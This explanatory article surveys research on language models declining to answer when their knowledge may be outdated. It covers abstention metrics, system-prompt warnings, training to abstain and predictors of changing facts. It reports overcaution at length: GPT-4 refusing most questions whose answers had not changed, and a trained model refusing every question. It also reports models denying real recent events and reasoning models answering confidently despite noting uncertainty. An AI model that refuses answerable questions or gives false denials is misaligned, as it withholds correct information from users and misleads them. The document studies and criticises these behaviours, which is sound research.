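# When language models decline to answer because their information may be outdated: warnings, update predictions and needless refusals

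## Outdated answers and the ways a model can decline

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Most of its factual knowledge comes from its training text, which doesn't cover events after training ends. Many systems now also fetch web pages or news articles when a user asks a question, a technique called retrieval, but those pages can be old too. In both cases, the model may give an outdated answer, which is one that was once true but no longer is when the user asks. One remedy is for the model to decline to give a definite answer, which researchers call abstention. However, much old information is still right, so a model that declines too readily withholds correct answers.

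*NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how news articles change after publication, gives the example "The White House is on lockdown after a vehicle struck a security barrier." A later version of the article reported that the lockdown had lasted about an hour. Suppose a model has only the first version. Its answer to "Can I visit right now?" would be outdated within hours, but its answer to "What did the vehicle strike?" (a security barrier) would still be correct in ten years. Both answers come from the same sentence and are equally old, so a model deciding whether to decline has to consider how long the particular fact lasts as well as how old the information is.

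### Three dates

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) distinguish the training cutoff, after which the model's training data contains little or nothing, from the date of the retrieved document, if there is one, and the date of the question. An answer from memory can be outdated by changes between the cutoff and the question, and an answer from a retrieved document by changes between the document's date and the question. In the White House case, the cutoff hardly matters, because two hours between an article published at ten in the morning and a question asked at noon are enough to make "no, you can't visit" wrong.

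Retrieval can therefore also produce outdated answers. In *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 articles from a Google search and asked it, in June 2022, what the US tax agency had announced that week. The right answer was that the agency would finish processing its backlog of 2021 returns. The search had found articles from January, and GPT-3 answered that the agency would begin processing returns as soon as January 24, even though the prompt included the dates of both the question and the articles.

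The training cutoff is the least clear of the three dates. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which can differ from one source of text to another. In its example, someone takes tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but was trained on the 2022 tax code. One cause is that each month's web crawl contains a lot of older text. The gap can be large. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives a declared cutoff of July 2024 and a cutoff of September 2023 as measured by test questions, while the model itself, when asked, named September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of the opposite error, that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, and recommends the release date as the safe upper bound. A researcher who sorts questions into "before" and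 "after" the cutoff will therefore misclassify some.

### Changed facts, new events and inventions

A fact that has changed is different from an event the model has no information about. "Who governs Pennsylvania?" had an answer at the cutoff and may have a different one now. Zhang and Choi's example of the second kind is "How much was the deal between Elon Musk and Twitter worth?", to which a model trained before the deal has no old answer. In the White House case, "Has the driver been charged?" would be the same kind of question for a model with only the first article. An estimate of how long facts last helps with changed facts but much less with new events, where the model has to detect that it lacks the relevant information.

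Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, make the first idea exact. They treat a fact as an entity plus a relation (Pennsylvania, governor) and look up its recorded holders in Wikidata, a public database. The fact has changed if

recorded answer at the model's cutoff ≠ recorded answer at the date of the database snapshot.

The definition ignores whether the model ever learned the earlier answer. What the model outputs is a separate matter, and its wrong answers are of different kinds. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. This is the simplest kind of outdated answer, because Wolf held the office at the cutoff. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had already left by the cutoff. For the Croatian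 club NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that matches no recorded coach. Elbadry and colleagues class this answer as a fabrication, though they concede that a gap in the database would produce the same mismatch.

The same model also said that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. The answer is outdated because Toshiba is a former owner, but the change happened before the cutoff, so the passage of time since training did not cause the error. A method that checks only for changes after the cutoff is not designed to catch it.

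### Forms of declining

A model whose information may be outdated can reply in several ways. It could refuse to answer the would-be visitor, on the grounds that it does not have up-to-date information. It could give an answer tied to a time, such as that the White House was on lockdown as of the ten o'clock report. It could answer in part, confirming the crash and the lockdown but leaving open whether the building has reopened. Or it could search, or offer to. Kasai and colleagues favour something like this last option. They think GPT-3 should have told the user or the retrieval system that it lacked the evidence, so that one of them could look further.

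*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats abstention as a spectrum, with full refusal at one end and mixtures of answering and declining in the middle. That description seems right, but it complicates measurement because each study has to decide which responses count as abstention, and studies draw the line in different places.

Spangher and colleagues let the model decline only with one fixed sentence, and their prompt forbids it to add anything else. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) count only the output "No Answer" as abstention. Many of their questions have no answer for reasons unrelated to outdated information. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, after her divorce in 1965. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define abstention more broadly, to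 include caveats, expressions of uncertainty and partial answers. They use a second language model to judge which replies qualify, and it was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

Zhang and Choi use a keyword rule that counts a reply as an abstention if it refers to the September 2021 cutoff given in the prompt or mentions real-time information, even when an answer follows. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) instead grades whether the reply deserves credit as an answer. Under its strict grading, an answer given as of a past date earns credit only if the fact has evidently not changed since then, and a refusal earns none, even if it was sensible.

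In May 2023, when Joe Biden was US president, a user asked ChatGPT who the current president was. It replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, that Biden was president at that time, and that the user should check.

| Study | How its rule would treat that reply |
|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues | Not allowed: the model must answer directly or refuse flatly |
| Zhou and colleagues | An answer |
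| Kirichenko and colleagues | Most likely an abstention, because of the caveats |
| Zhang and Choi | An abstention |
| Vu and colleagues | A correct answer, provided the fact has evidently not changed |

The user in this case got the right name and a reasonable warning. The response would count as a success in one study and as a needless refusal in another.

Studies also differ on when a model should decline. Kirichenko and colleagues compare two versions of a regularly updated question set, from October 28 and December 18, 2024, and label a question as one to decline if its answer changed in between. They use the same two dates for every model. If a fact changed in early 2024, a model with a 2023 cutoff is therefore expected to answer, even though its training data contains only the old answer. For both reasons, two papers may report abstention rates of 60% and 30% for the same behaviour.

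### Four outcomes and three rates

Set the disputed replies aside and suppose that every reply is either an answer or a refusal. There are then four outcomes.

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Available answer is outdated | Outdated answer | Correct abstention |
| Available answer still holds | Good answer | Needless refusal |

"Available" means present in the model's training data or in the retrieved page. Declining to answer the visitor's question is a correct abstention, while declining to say what the vehicle struck is a needless refusal. Questions about new events belong in the top row when the model has no supported answer, although any answer it gives there may be invented rather than outdated.

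Three rates describe how well a model does:

- The share of outdated cases caught is correct abstentions divided by the whole top row. Many papers call it recall.
- The needless refusal rate is needless refusals divided by the whole bottom row.
- The precision of refusals is correct abstentions divided by all refusals.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the available answer is outdated for 20 and still holds for 80. Two models each decline 30 questions. Model A declines 18 of the outdated ones and 12 of the others. Model B declines 30 at random, averaging 6 of the outdated ones and 24 of the others.

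| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions | 18 | 6 |
| Outdated answers | 2 | 14 |
| Needless refusals | 12 | 24 |
| Good answers | 68 | 56 |
| Abstention rate | 30% | 30% |
| Outdated cases caught | 90% | 30% |
| Needless refusal rate | 15% | 30% |
| Precision of refusals | 60% | 20% |

Both models have the same abstention rate, but declining did not make Model B's remaining answers more reliable. One in five is outdated, the same share as if it had never declined, and it withheld 24 good answers. An abstention rate alone therefore doesn't measure quality, even when it is split by date. *LLMLagBench* reports that GPT-OSS-120B refused 5.9% of questions from before its measured cutoff and 32.2% of those from after it. Refusals are more common after the cutoff, as they should be, but the two figures don't show how many refusals of pre-cutoff questions withheld a good answer.

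None of the three rates is enough on its own either. A model that declines everything catches 100% of outdated cases, but its needless refusal rate is also 100%. Precision depends on the share of questions that are outdated, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Model A catches 90% of outdated cases and has a needless refusal rate of 15%. If half the questions are outdated, its precision is about 86%. If one in twenty is outdated, its precision is 24%, so about three in four refusals are needless. A method can therefore look precise on a test with many changed facts, while most of its refusals in ordinary use are needless.

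Recall can also be misleading. The table of outcomes in Wen and colleagues' survey has a fifth cell, for questions that the model should answer but gets wrong for a reason other than outdated information, and the survey's recall formula counts those errors as missed abstentions. Suppose 8 of Model A's 68 good answers were errors of this kind. Its recall under that formula would be 18 out of 28, or 64%, even though it catches outdated answers as well as before. How much harm each kind of error does depends on the use.

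### The main question sets

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of questions. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) takes questions from existing collections, many of them real search queries, and adds short timelines that give the current answer, the previous one, and the dates when each was correct. For instance, Reggie Miller held the NBA record for most three-point shots in 2005, and Ray Allen held it in 2014.

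FreshQA, from Vu and colleagues, has 600 questions in four groups: fast-changing questions, whose answers typically change within a year or less; slow-changing questions, whose answers typically change over several years; never-changing questions, whose answers almost never change; and questions based on false premises.

RealTimeQA, from Kasai and colleagues, drew about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from news quizzes. It mostly tests knowledge of new events, and only about 12% of its questions can be answered without recent information.

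Outdated answers are much more common in these test sets than in everyday use. In the part of SituatedQA that Zhang and Choi later used to test confidence, 157 of 322 answers had changed between 2018 and 2021. But in one of the collections behind SituatedQA, only about 16.5% of questions had answers that depended on time or place, and fewer still would have changed in any given three years. Precision measured on the first mix will therefore overstate how precise a method is when it has to work on the second.

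The question sets also go out of date. According to *NeoQA* (2025), RealTimeQA's questions run from June 2022 to January 2024, so a model trained on text from 2025 may well have learned the answers. FreshQA's maintainers revise its answers as the world changes, and *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for false statements by models, chose it over RealTimeQA for that reason.

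## What models do by default and under a general warning

The simplest remedy for old information is to tell the model that its information is old. Developers usually put this warning in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message. The warning is general because its wording stays the same whatever the user asks. It requires no extra training and no data on which facts change.

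### How a general warning works

A model may act as if it estimates, perhaps very poorly, how likely each of its answers is to be outdated, and declines when the estimate passes some threshold. On this view, a general warning lowers the threshold for every question but does little to improve the estimates, so the model still has to judge which facts are likely to go out of date. The extra refusals will mostly replace outdated answers if it judges well, but will replace good answers about as often if it judges badly.

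Some warnings give the model more information than others. The simplest say only that its information might be out of date, and Spangher and colleagues used one of these in their test on news articles. Others include dates. According to Zhang and Choi, OpenAI's documentation in 2023 recommended a system prompt that asked for concise answers and gave both the knowledge cutoff (September 2021) and the current date. Dates are more useful because the model can calculate how much time has passed. If a user asks a question in May 2023, twenty months have passed since the cutoff. That is long enough for the NBA to have a new champion, but much shorter than the time then left in the US president's term. A model that made this calculation would warn the user that its answer about the NBA champion might be outdated, and would answer a question about the president without a warning.

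Longer warnings list the situations in which the model should decline, or give it a role, such as a well-informed person from the month of the cutoff talking to someone from today. A developer can also show the model an example of a refusal.

Zhou and colleagues tried this last method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with questions about who held a post or played for a team in a given period. In every prompt, they told the model to print "No Answer" if a question had no correct answer. When they added one worked example in which "No Answer" was the right reply, the model declined more of the questions that had no answer but also more of those that had one, as it would if its threshold for declining were lower.

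### GPT-4's refusals in 2023

Zhang and Choi tested the warning with two dates on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, using the 322 SituatedQA questions. The answers to just under half of these questions changed between 2018 and 2021. GPT-4 declined 86% of the questions overall, including 95% of those with changed answers and 79% of those with unchanged ones. These percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers of questions.

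| | Answer had changed | Answer had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 declined | 149 | 130 |
| GPT-4 answered | 8 | 35 |

About 53% of GPT-4's refusals were on questions whose answers had changed, compared with the 49% expected if it had declined at random. Treating each refusal as a high score and each answer as a low one gives an AUROC of 0.58. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random changed question above a random unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The answers GPT-4 did give were more reliable than average, since only about one in five came from the changed group. But it gave only 43 answers, and it declined four in five of the questions whose answers had not changed.

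This test was hard because all the questions concern facts that can change over time, and GPT-4 had to tell which of them had changed within three years. One question whose answer had not changed asks how many episodes there are of *Touching Evil*, a television series that had ended. GPT-4 would surely have declined much less often on questions about facts that don't change, such as the boiling point of water.

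The labels also fit GPT-4's situation poorly, because they mark changes between 2018 and 2021, while the warning was about changes between September 2021 and May 2023. GPT-4 may well have been able to give the 2021 answer to a question in the changed group, in which case declining could have been needless. Some answers in the unchanged group may have changed in 2022, which would make declining correct. The figures of 95% and 79% therefore show how GPT-4 responded to the two groups of questions, but only roughly how often declining was correct.

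The keyword rule counted any mention of the cutoff as a refusal, so some of the 130 users listed as unchanged would still have received an answer. When a user asked ChatGPT in May 2023 who had won the last NBA championship, it said that it could not name the most recent winner, but added that the Milwaukee Bucks were the champions as of its last update. It had answered a question about the current president in the same way. The answer about the president was still correct, but the one about the NBA was out of date because another season had finished. The user could not have told from the two replies which answer was more likely to be wrong. Zhang and Choi also complain that GPT-4, besides declining too often, gave no indication of how often an answer tends to change.

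### Twenty models without a warning, and with one

Two years after the GPT-4 test, which covered one model with one prompt, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. The benchmark covers six reasons for declining, including outdated information, false premises and missing details. The models, most of them from 2024, include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. All of these have since had successors, so the results describe an older generation.

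The replies to outdated questions ranged from sensible to absurd. When asked for the current audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*, Qwen2.5 32B said it was last updated in September 2023 and referred the user to Rotten Tomatoes. OLMo 7B, a weaker model, answered "President Hillary Clinton" when asked which incumbent president anywhere in the world had most recently lost a bid for re-election.

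Yet a model doesn't have to be strong to catch outdated questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the less accurate models in the test, declined 95% of the questions in this category. GPT-4 had declined the same share of changed questions in 2023. The Llama figure isn't very stable, since it was 74% on a smaller sample with 100 questions from each dataset. One reason may be that few FreshQA answers can have changed in the seven weeks between the two versions that Kirichenko and colleagues compared. Still, if a small model can score 95%, catching outdated questions is probably easier than doing so without declining the rest.

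On FreshQA, the models that answered more questions correctly also declined fewer of the questions they should have declined. This may partly reflect how ready each model is to answer. Even if no model could tell changed facts from unchanged ones, the readier models would get more questions about unchanged facts right and decline fewer questions about changed ones. Model size made almost no difference across the whole benchmark. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) declined 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions they should have declined.

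#### Where the caution comes from

Kirichenko and colleagues also examined when in training models learn to decline. They used Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The developers started with a base model, which only continues text, and turned it into an assistant by training it to imitate sample replies and then on comparisons between better and worse ones. These stages generally increased correct abstention, but on outdated information precision fell, meaning a larger share of the refusals was needless. This suggests that assistants learn in training to talk about their cutoff and then do it too broadly, which would also explain GPT-4's behaviour.

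Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, had the opposite effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were based on. The percentages are averages over all the datasets, so they cover much more than outdated information.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model made from it | Correct abstentions, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
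|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66%, 46% | 78%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 | 71%, 43% | 75%, 80% |

The average loss is 24 percentage points, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as a drop of 24%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that something was missing or uncertain, then gave a definite answer anyway. The loss may depend on how a model is trained, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

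#### The effect of a longer warning

Kirichenko and colleagues then added a long system prompt. In it, they gave December 2023 as the cutoff and asked the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would. They also told it to reply "I don't know" when there isn't enough evidence for an answer, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, vague or based on a mistake. With this prompt, ordinary and reasoning models both declined more of the questions they should have declined, and precision did not fall much.

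This is the best evidence here for general warnings, but it covers the benchmark as a whole, and only a small part of the prompt concerns time. The gain could come largely from vague questions and false premises. Precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where fewer questions call for a refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend the prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it makes models any better at detecting gaps in their information.

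AbstentionBench also disagrees with Zhang and Choi about which questions a model should refuse. It excludes the time-dependent part of SituatedQA, on the view that such questions typically have more than one answer, depending on the date, rather than none. By this standard, GPT-4 should not have declined any of the 322 questions. The right reply to "Who got the most passing yards in the NFL?" would be a name and a date. This seems the better view for most uses, although it assumes that the user will notice the date.

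### Training a model to decline

A developer can also train the model itself to decline. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou and colleagues did this with TimeQA, a collection of over 20,000 questions about facts that hold for a limited time. Each question comes with a long article and asks about a particular period. One asks which position the Swedish officer Carl Eric Almgren took after October 1969, and the article gives the answer, chief of the army. Another asks for Paula Hitler's family name after April 1957, and the right reply is "No Answer" because the article doesn't support any answer.

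Questions like the second differ from outdated ones. The test treats the article as complete, and the question concerns a fixed period in the past, so the article's age doesn't matter. An outdated answer is supported by the text, but the world has since changed. Suppose a user asks who the governor of Pennsylvania is, and the model has a 2022 article that names Tom Wolf. A model that has learned to look for support in the text would find support for answering "Tom Wolf". The study therefore shows how training can shift a model's readiness to decline, but it is only indirect evidence about outdated answers.

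#### The method

Zhou and colleagues began with OpenAI's o1, which wrote out step-by-step reasoning for some of the training questions. They kept only the cases in which o1 reached the right answer, 2,119 for the easier half of TimeQA and 1,045 for the harder half, and had small Qwen2.5 models imitate them. After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. Every reply in the required format earned 0.5 points. On top of that:

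- On a question without an answer, "No Answer" earned 1 point and anything else earned 0.
- On a question with an answer, "No Answer" earned 0, and an attempt earned up to 2 points depending on how closely it matched the right answer.

A right answer could thus earn twice as much as a right refusal, which gives the model some reason to guess.

The model wrote four replies to each question, and each reply's score counted relative to the other three:

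advantage = (reward − average reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For example, a question without an answer might get one reply of "No Answer" and three that give names. If all four have the right format, their rewards are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantage of "No Answer" is about 1.7 and that of each name is about −0.6. But if all four replies give names, their rewards are the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about declining from that question. This matters because only 12.4% of the easier training questions had no answer.

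#### The results

The training increased the number of correct replies. The trained model with 1.5 billion parameters gave exactly the right reply to 43.4% of the easier test questions and 35.8% of the harder ones. GPT-4o, which is much larger but did not have this training, scored 40.0% and 30.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did slightly better than the trained model, with 44.1% and 37.1%.

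The trained model did much worse on refusals. On the easier questions, it failed to refuse more than half of those that had no answer, and about two in three of its refusals were needless. Zhou and colleagues then tried training on a different mix of questions, half of which had no answer.

| Test result on the easier questions | 12.4% of training questions without an answer | 50% of training questions without an answer |
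|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions, out of 322 | 123 (38%) | 322 (100%) |
| Needless refusals, out of 2,544 | 228 (9%) | 2,544 (100%) |
| Precision of refusals | 35% | 11% |
| Exactly right replies | 43.4% | 11.2% |

With the balanced mix, the model declined every question in the test. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut: "No Answer" is much easier to learn than reasoning about dates, so when it is correct for half the questions, the model learns to give it every time. They did not find a mix that avoids both problems. A share between 12.4% and 50% might work better, but a developer would have to search for it, and the right share for one set of questions could be wrong for another.

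The effect on other kinds of questions was even less predictable. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 reading questions from SQuAD 2.0, which doesn't focus on time. The text contained no answer to 1,531 of them. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was far too cautious, declining 1,266 of the unanswerable questions but also 1,047 of the 1,469 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier half of TimeQA, it declined only 11 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones, so the training had left it almost unable to decline questions unlike those it had practised on.

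Imitating the right answers, without the reasoning and the rewards, carried over better in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Its correct abstentions on SQuAD rose from 193 to 1,062, while its needless refusals rose from 19 to 330. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The warnings to GPT-4 also increased needless refusals, but with a much smaller benefit.

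### What Anthropic tells its assistants

Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude assistants. The prompt of 1 September 2026 in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a general warning of the longer sort. It gives the end of June 2026 as the point past which the model can't answer reliably, and it supplies the current date. It instructs the model to answer as a highly informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. This instruction is almost the same as the one in the prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

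Anthropic wants the model to answer questions about facts that change over time, and to date its answers. If a user asks who currently holds an office, the model should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user asks about something that may have happened after the cutoff, the model should say that it often can't know whether it did. Caveats should be brief. Apart from its length, ChatGPT's reply about President Biden in 2023 would have come close to following these instructions.

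The model must still decide which facts are likely to go out of date. Under the prompt, it should mention its cutoff only when relevant, but it should also warn the user wherever newer information could have superseded what it knows. The second instruction could apply to nearly everything, from the price of eggs to the number of known moons of Saturn, and the prompt's only example is officeholders.

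The gap between the cutoff and the date of the prompt is also two months, compared with twenty in the GPT-4 test. Far fewer facts change in two months, so a flat refusal would more often be needless and a dated answer would more often be right. The gap grows as the model stays in service, but only the current date is updated while the warning's wording stays the same, so the model has to work out what the new date implies.

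Anthropic uses the same prompt to correct one fact. The model should refer users who need support for an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the one run by NEDA, an older organisation, no longer operates. The model doesn't have to judge whether this fact is likely to have changed, but someone at the company first had to notice the change and think it important enough to include.

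These prompts cover only some uses of Claude. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is turned on. The published prompts also don't apply to products that other companies build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, so those companies have to write their own warnings if they want any.

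### Denying a real event

When a user mentions a recent event, the model sometimes insists that it didn't happen. Unlike a refusal, which leaves the question open and lets the user look elsewhere, a denial gives the user a false answer, and often the user is better informed than the model.

The system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and was inaugurated on January 20, 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares successive Claude prompts on his weblog, explains that the model would otherwise have denied this. Its training data ended too early, and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, so a true report of the later event looked like that false claim. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026. The problem was real enough for a developer to write a correction into the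 prompt, but this case doesn't show how often models deny events in general.

A general warning could easily fail here because the model had a specific reason to think the claim false, and a reminder that its information may be old doesn't remove that reason. Denials are also easy to miscount. If a model replies, "As of my September 2021 cutoff, no such event has taken place," the keyword rule that Zhang and Choi used would count the reply as an abstention, even though the user may conclude that the event is a hoax.

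Anthropic addresses the problem with a rule that Claude Fable 5.1, without search, should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify. Some of these claims are false, so the rule prevents some correct denials. For example, if a user asks about an invented report that a politician died in August, the model has to leave the matter open. But a model without search usually can't tell an invented report from a real one, and if it habitually denied both, it would mislead users who ask about real events.

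If the developer knows about an event, it can address it more directly by telling the model about it in the prompt. In the prompt of 9 November 2026 in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells the model that it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic explains that this happened after the model's training data ended, and tells the model to confirm the suspension if a user asks. Since this notice can also go out of date, the model is told to look for newer information if it can search, and otherwise to suggest that the user check Anthropic's website.

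## Predicting which sentences and questions will go out of date

A general warning leaves the model to judge which facts are likely to have changed. A developer can instead use a separate predictor, often a much smaller model trained on examples of what did and didn't change. Researchers have built such predictors for sentences in news articles and for users' questions. Separating three meanings of "changeable" helps in comparing their scores.

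### Could change, will change soon, has changed

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a test set from 2023 still listed China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", although India had overtaken it.

- Could the answer change? Yes, since populations grow and shrink.
- Will it change soon? Almost certainly not, because no other country is close to overtaking India.
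- Has it changed since the training cutoff? It has for a model with a cutoff in 2021, but not for one with a cutoff in 2025.

Only the answer to the third question shows whether the model's answer is outdated. This question is also the hardest, because it depends on the model's cutoff and the date when the user asks, as in Elbadry and colleagues' definition. A predictor that sees only the text of a user's question can at best estimate the answers to the first two.

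The difference is large in practice. Jiang and colleagues had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions in five older test sets, then looked up the current answers in July 2025.

| Test set | Released | Time-sensitive questions with a different answer by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% |
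| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% |

If a model knew only the 2019 answers to Natural Questions and declined every time-sensitive question, about three in four of its refusals would still have been needless six years later. The percentages are rough because some of the apparent changes are errors by the automatic lookup, which was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked. The age of a question set explains little of the variation, since two sets released within months of each other differ by 40 percentage points.

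### Building the news predictor

The predictor in *NewsEdits 2.0* learned from an archive of revised news articles that Spangher, Ren and colleagues published in *NewsEdits* (2022). The archive holds 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 mostly English-language outlets, dating from 2006 to 2021. At outlets known for breaking news, the median time between versions is under two hours.

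The archive shows which sentences changed, but an edited sentence may not have been out of date, since editors also fix grammar, add background and move paragraphs. Spangher and colleagues therefore worked in three steps.

1. People labelled the reasons for edits. Two journalists and a copy editor drew up 20 reasons, grouped as factual, stylistic, narrative and other. Eleven people with editing experience then applied them to 9,200 pairs of old and new sentences. Changing "is on lockdown" to "was on lockdown for about an hour" is a factual update, while adding the history of a damaged power plant is a narrative one.
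2. A model spread the labels. Spangher and colleagues trained a Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, to name the reason for an edit when it could see both versions. They then ran it over the archive.
3. A second model learned to predict. This Longformer saw only the old version and had to say whether a sentence would receive a factual update. It trained on 16,000 sentences, with updated and other sentences in equal numbers.

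Spangher and colleagues scored both models with F1, which combines the precision and recall of their predictions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The labelling model scored 59.4 on factual updates, so the second model learned from labels that were often wrong. The second model was tested against labels given by people, so its test scores don't have this problem.

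### How well it predicts

| Predictor | Text it saw | F1 on factual updates | All sentences classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Full article | 7.9 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | Full article | 15.4 | 85% |
| Trained Longformer | Sentence alone | 21.2 | 87% |
| Trained Longformer | Full article | 25.4 | 86% |
| Former journalist | Sentence alone | 41.2 | 69% |

The models score well in the last column only because most sentences receive no factual update, so a model can be right most of the time by rarely predicting one. The two columns together imply that the journalist found about 110 updates in every 1,000 test sentences, the trained Longformer about 25 and GPT-4 about 15. The journalist also made more than twice as many errors as the Longformer, most of them false alarms. By the same arithmetic, at most three in ten of the sentences the journalist flagged received a factual update.

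Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable, because an editor may happen to revise only one of two similar sentences. Giving the Longformer the whole article helped only a little, which suggests that most of the usable evidence is in the sentence itself.

Spangher and colleagues looked for that evidence by hand in 100 test sentences.

| The sentence contains | Factual update | No factual update |
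|---|---|---|
| A recent event | 50% | 8% |
| A developing event | 30% | 0% |
| A statistic | 28% | 8% |
| A request for information | 12% | 0% |
| A historical event | 0% | 17% |
| Opinion or analysis | 2% | 39% |
| Description | 10% | 50% |

With only 100 sentences, a feature with a figure of 0% is uncommon in that group but may still occur. Still, the pattern fits what editors do. For the 2022 study, Spangher and colleagues asked five journalists to predict revisions, and the journalists first worked out whether the main event was still going on.

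The predictor does much better on the sentences it rates most likely to change. Its precision on these was 0.74, so about three in four did receive a factual update. The top-rated sentences include "There are no immediate reports of casualties" and "His trial has not yet started." A developer could use these predictions to make a model more careful about a small number of sentences, and Spangher and colleagues later put them into GPT-4's prompt. But this precision doesn't help with the many updates that the predictor ranks lower.

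### Revised sentences and outdated facts

Precision would probably be lower than 0.74 in ordinary use. The training sentences came from articles in which editors had added more than 10% of the sentences and deleted more than 5%. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the data towards articles they knew would change. The test articles had also gone through at least one revision, whereas a retrieval system will often fetch articles that nobody revises. If the odds of an update were half as high, and the predictor caught the same share of updates with the same rate of false alarms, precision would fall from 0.74 to about 0.59.

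A factual update also doesn't always make an answer outdated. The factual group includes changes to quotations, such as replacing one witness's words with another's. The labelling model classed about 45% of the factual edits to existing sentences as changes of this kind. This may be why "The rebel group did not immediately comment" scores so highly, since reporters often add a comment later. Another high-scoring sentence is about Bernie Sanders raising $18.2 million in the first six weeks of a presidential campaign. That sum should stay correct because it covers a fixed period.

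The opposite error is more serious. A sentence can become false without anyone revising it, because the outlet publishes a new article instead or nobody thinks the old one is worth correcting. For example, one of the sentences the predictor rated least likely to change quotes Adam Price as leader of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Price stepped down in 2023. Editors don't usually revise old articles to reflect such changes, but a model that relied on this article to say who leads the party would now be wrong.

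The news predictor therefore estimates whether a sentence will change by the next version of the article. That suits a question asked a few hours after an earthquake, but it is a poor guide to facts that last for years before changing, which cause many of the outdated answers that models give from memory.

### A classifier for questions

In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler task of deciding whether a question's answer can change at all. Their collection, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages, including Russian, English, Arabic and Chinese. Most came from users of an AI chat assistant. GPT-4.1 wrote another 1,449 because too few of the users' questions had stable answers.

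Linguists labelled each question as stable ("evergreen") or changeable ("mutable"). They generally treated a fact as stable if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, and otherwise relied on common sense about the subject. "What is the total area of Europe?" is stable, while "Which country has the longest railway?" and "How old is Mike Tyson?" are changeable. Facts that meet the 20-to-30-year rule can still change. China had been the most populous country for far longer than 30 years before India overtook it, so linguists applying the rule strictly would have labelled that answer stable.

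The classifier, EG-E5, uses an existing language model that turns a question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Pletenev and colleagues trained it to output the probability that the answer is stable. Its only input is the question, without a date, a training cutoff or an answer, so it estimates only whether the answer could change.

They compared it with general-purpose models given ten worked examples in their prompts. The scores are weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 for stable questions and the F1 for changeable ones, with more weight on the larger group.

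| Model | Weighted F1, average over seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
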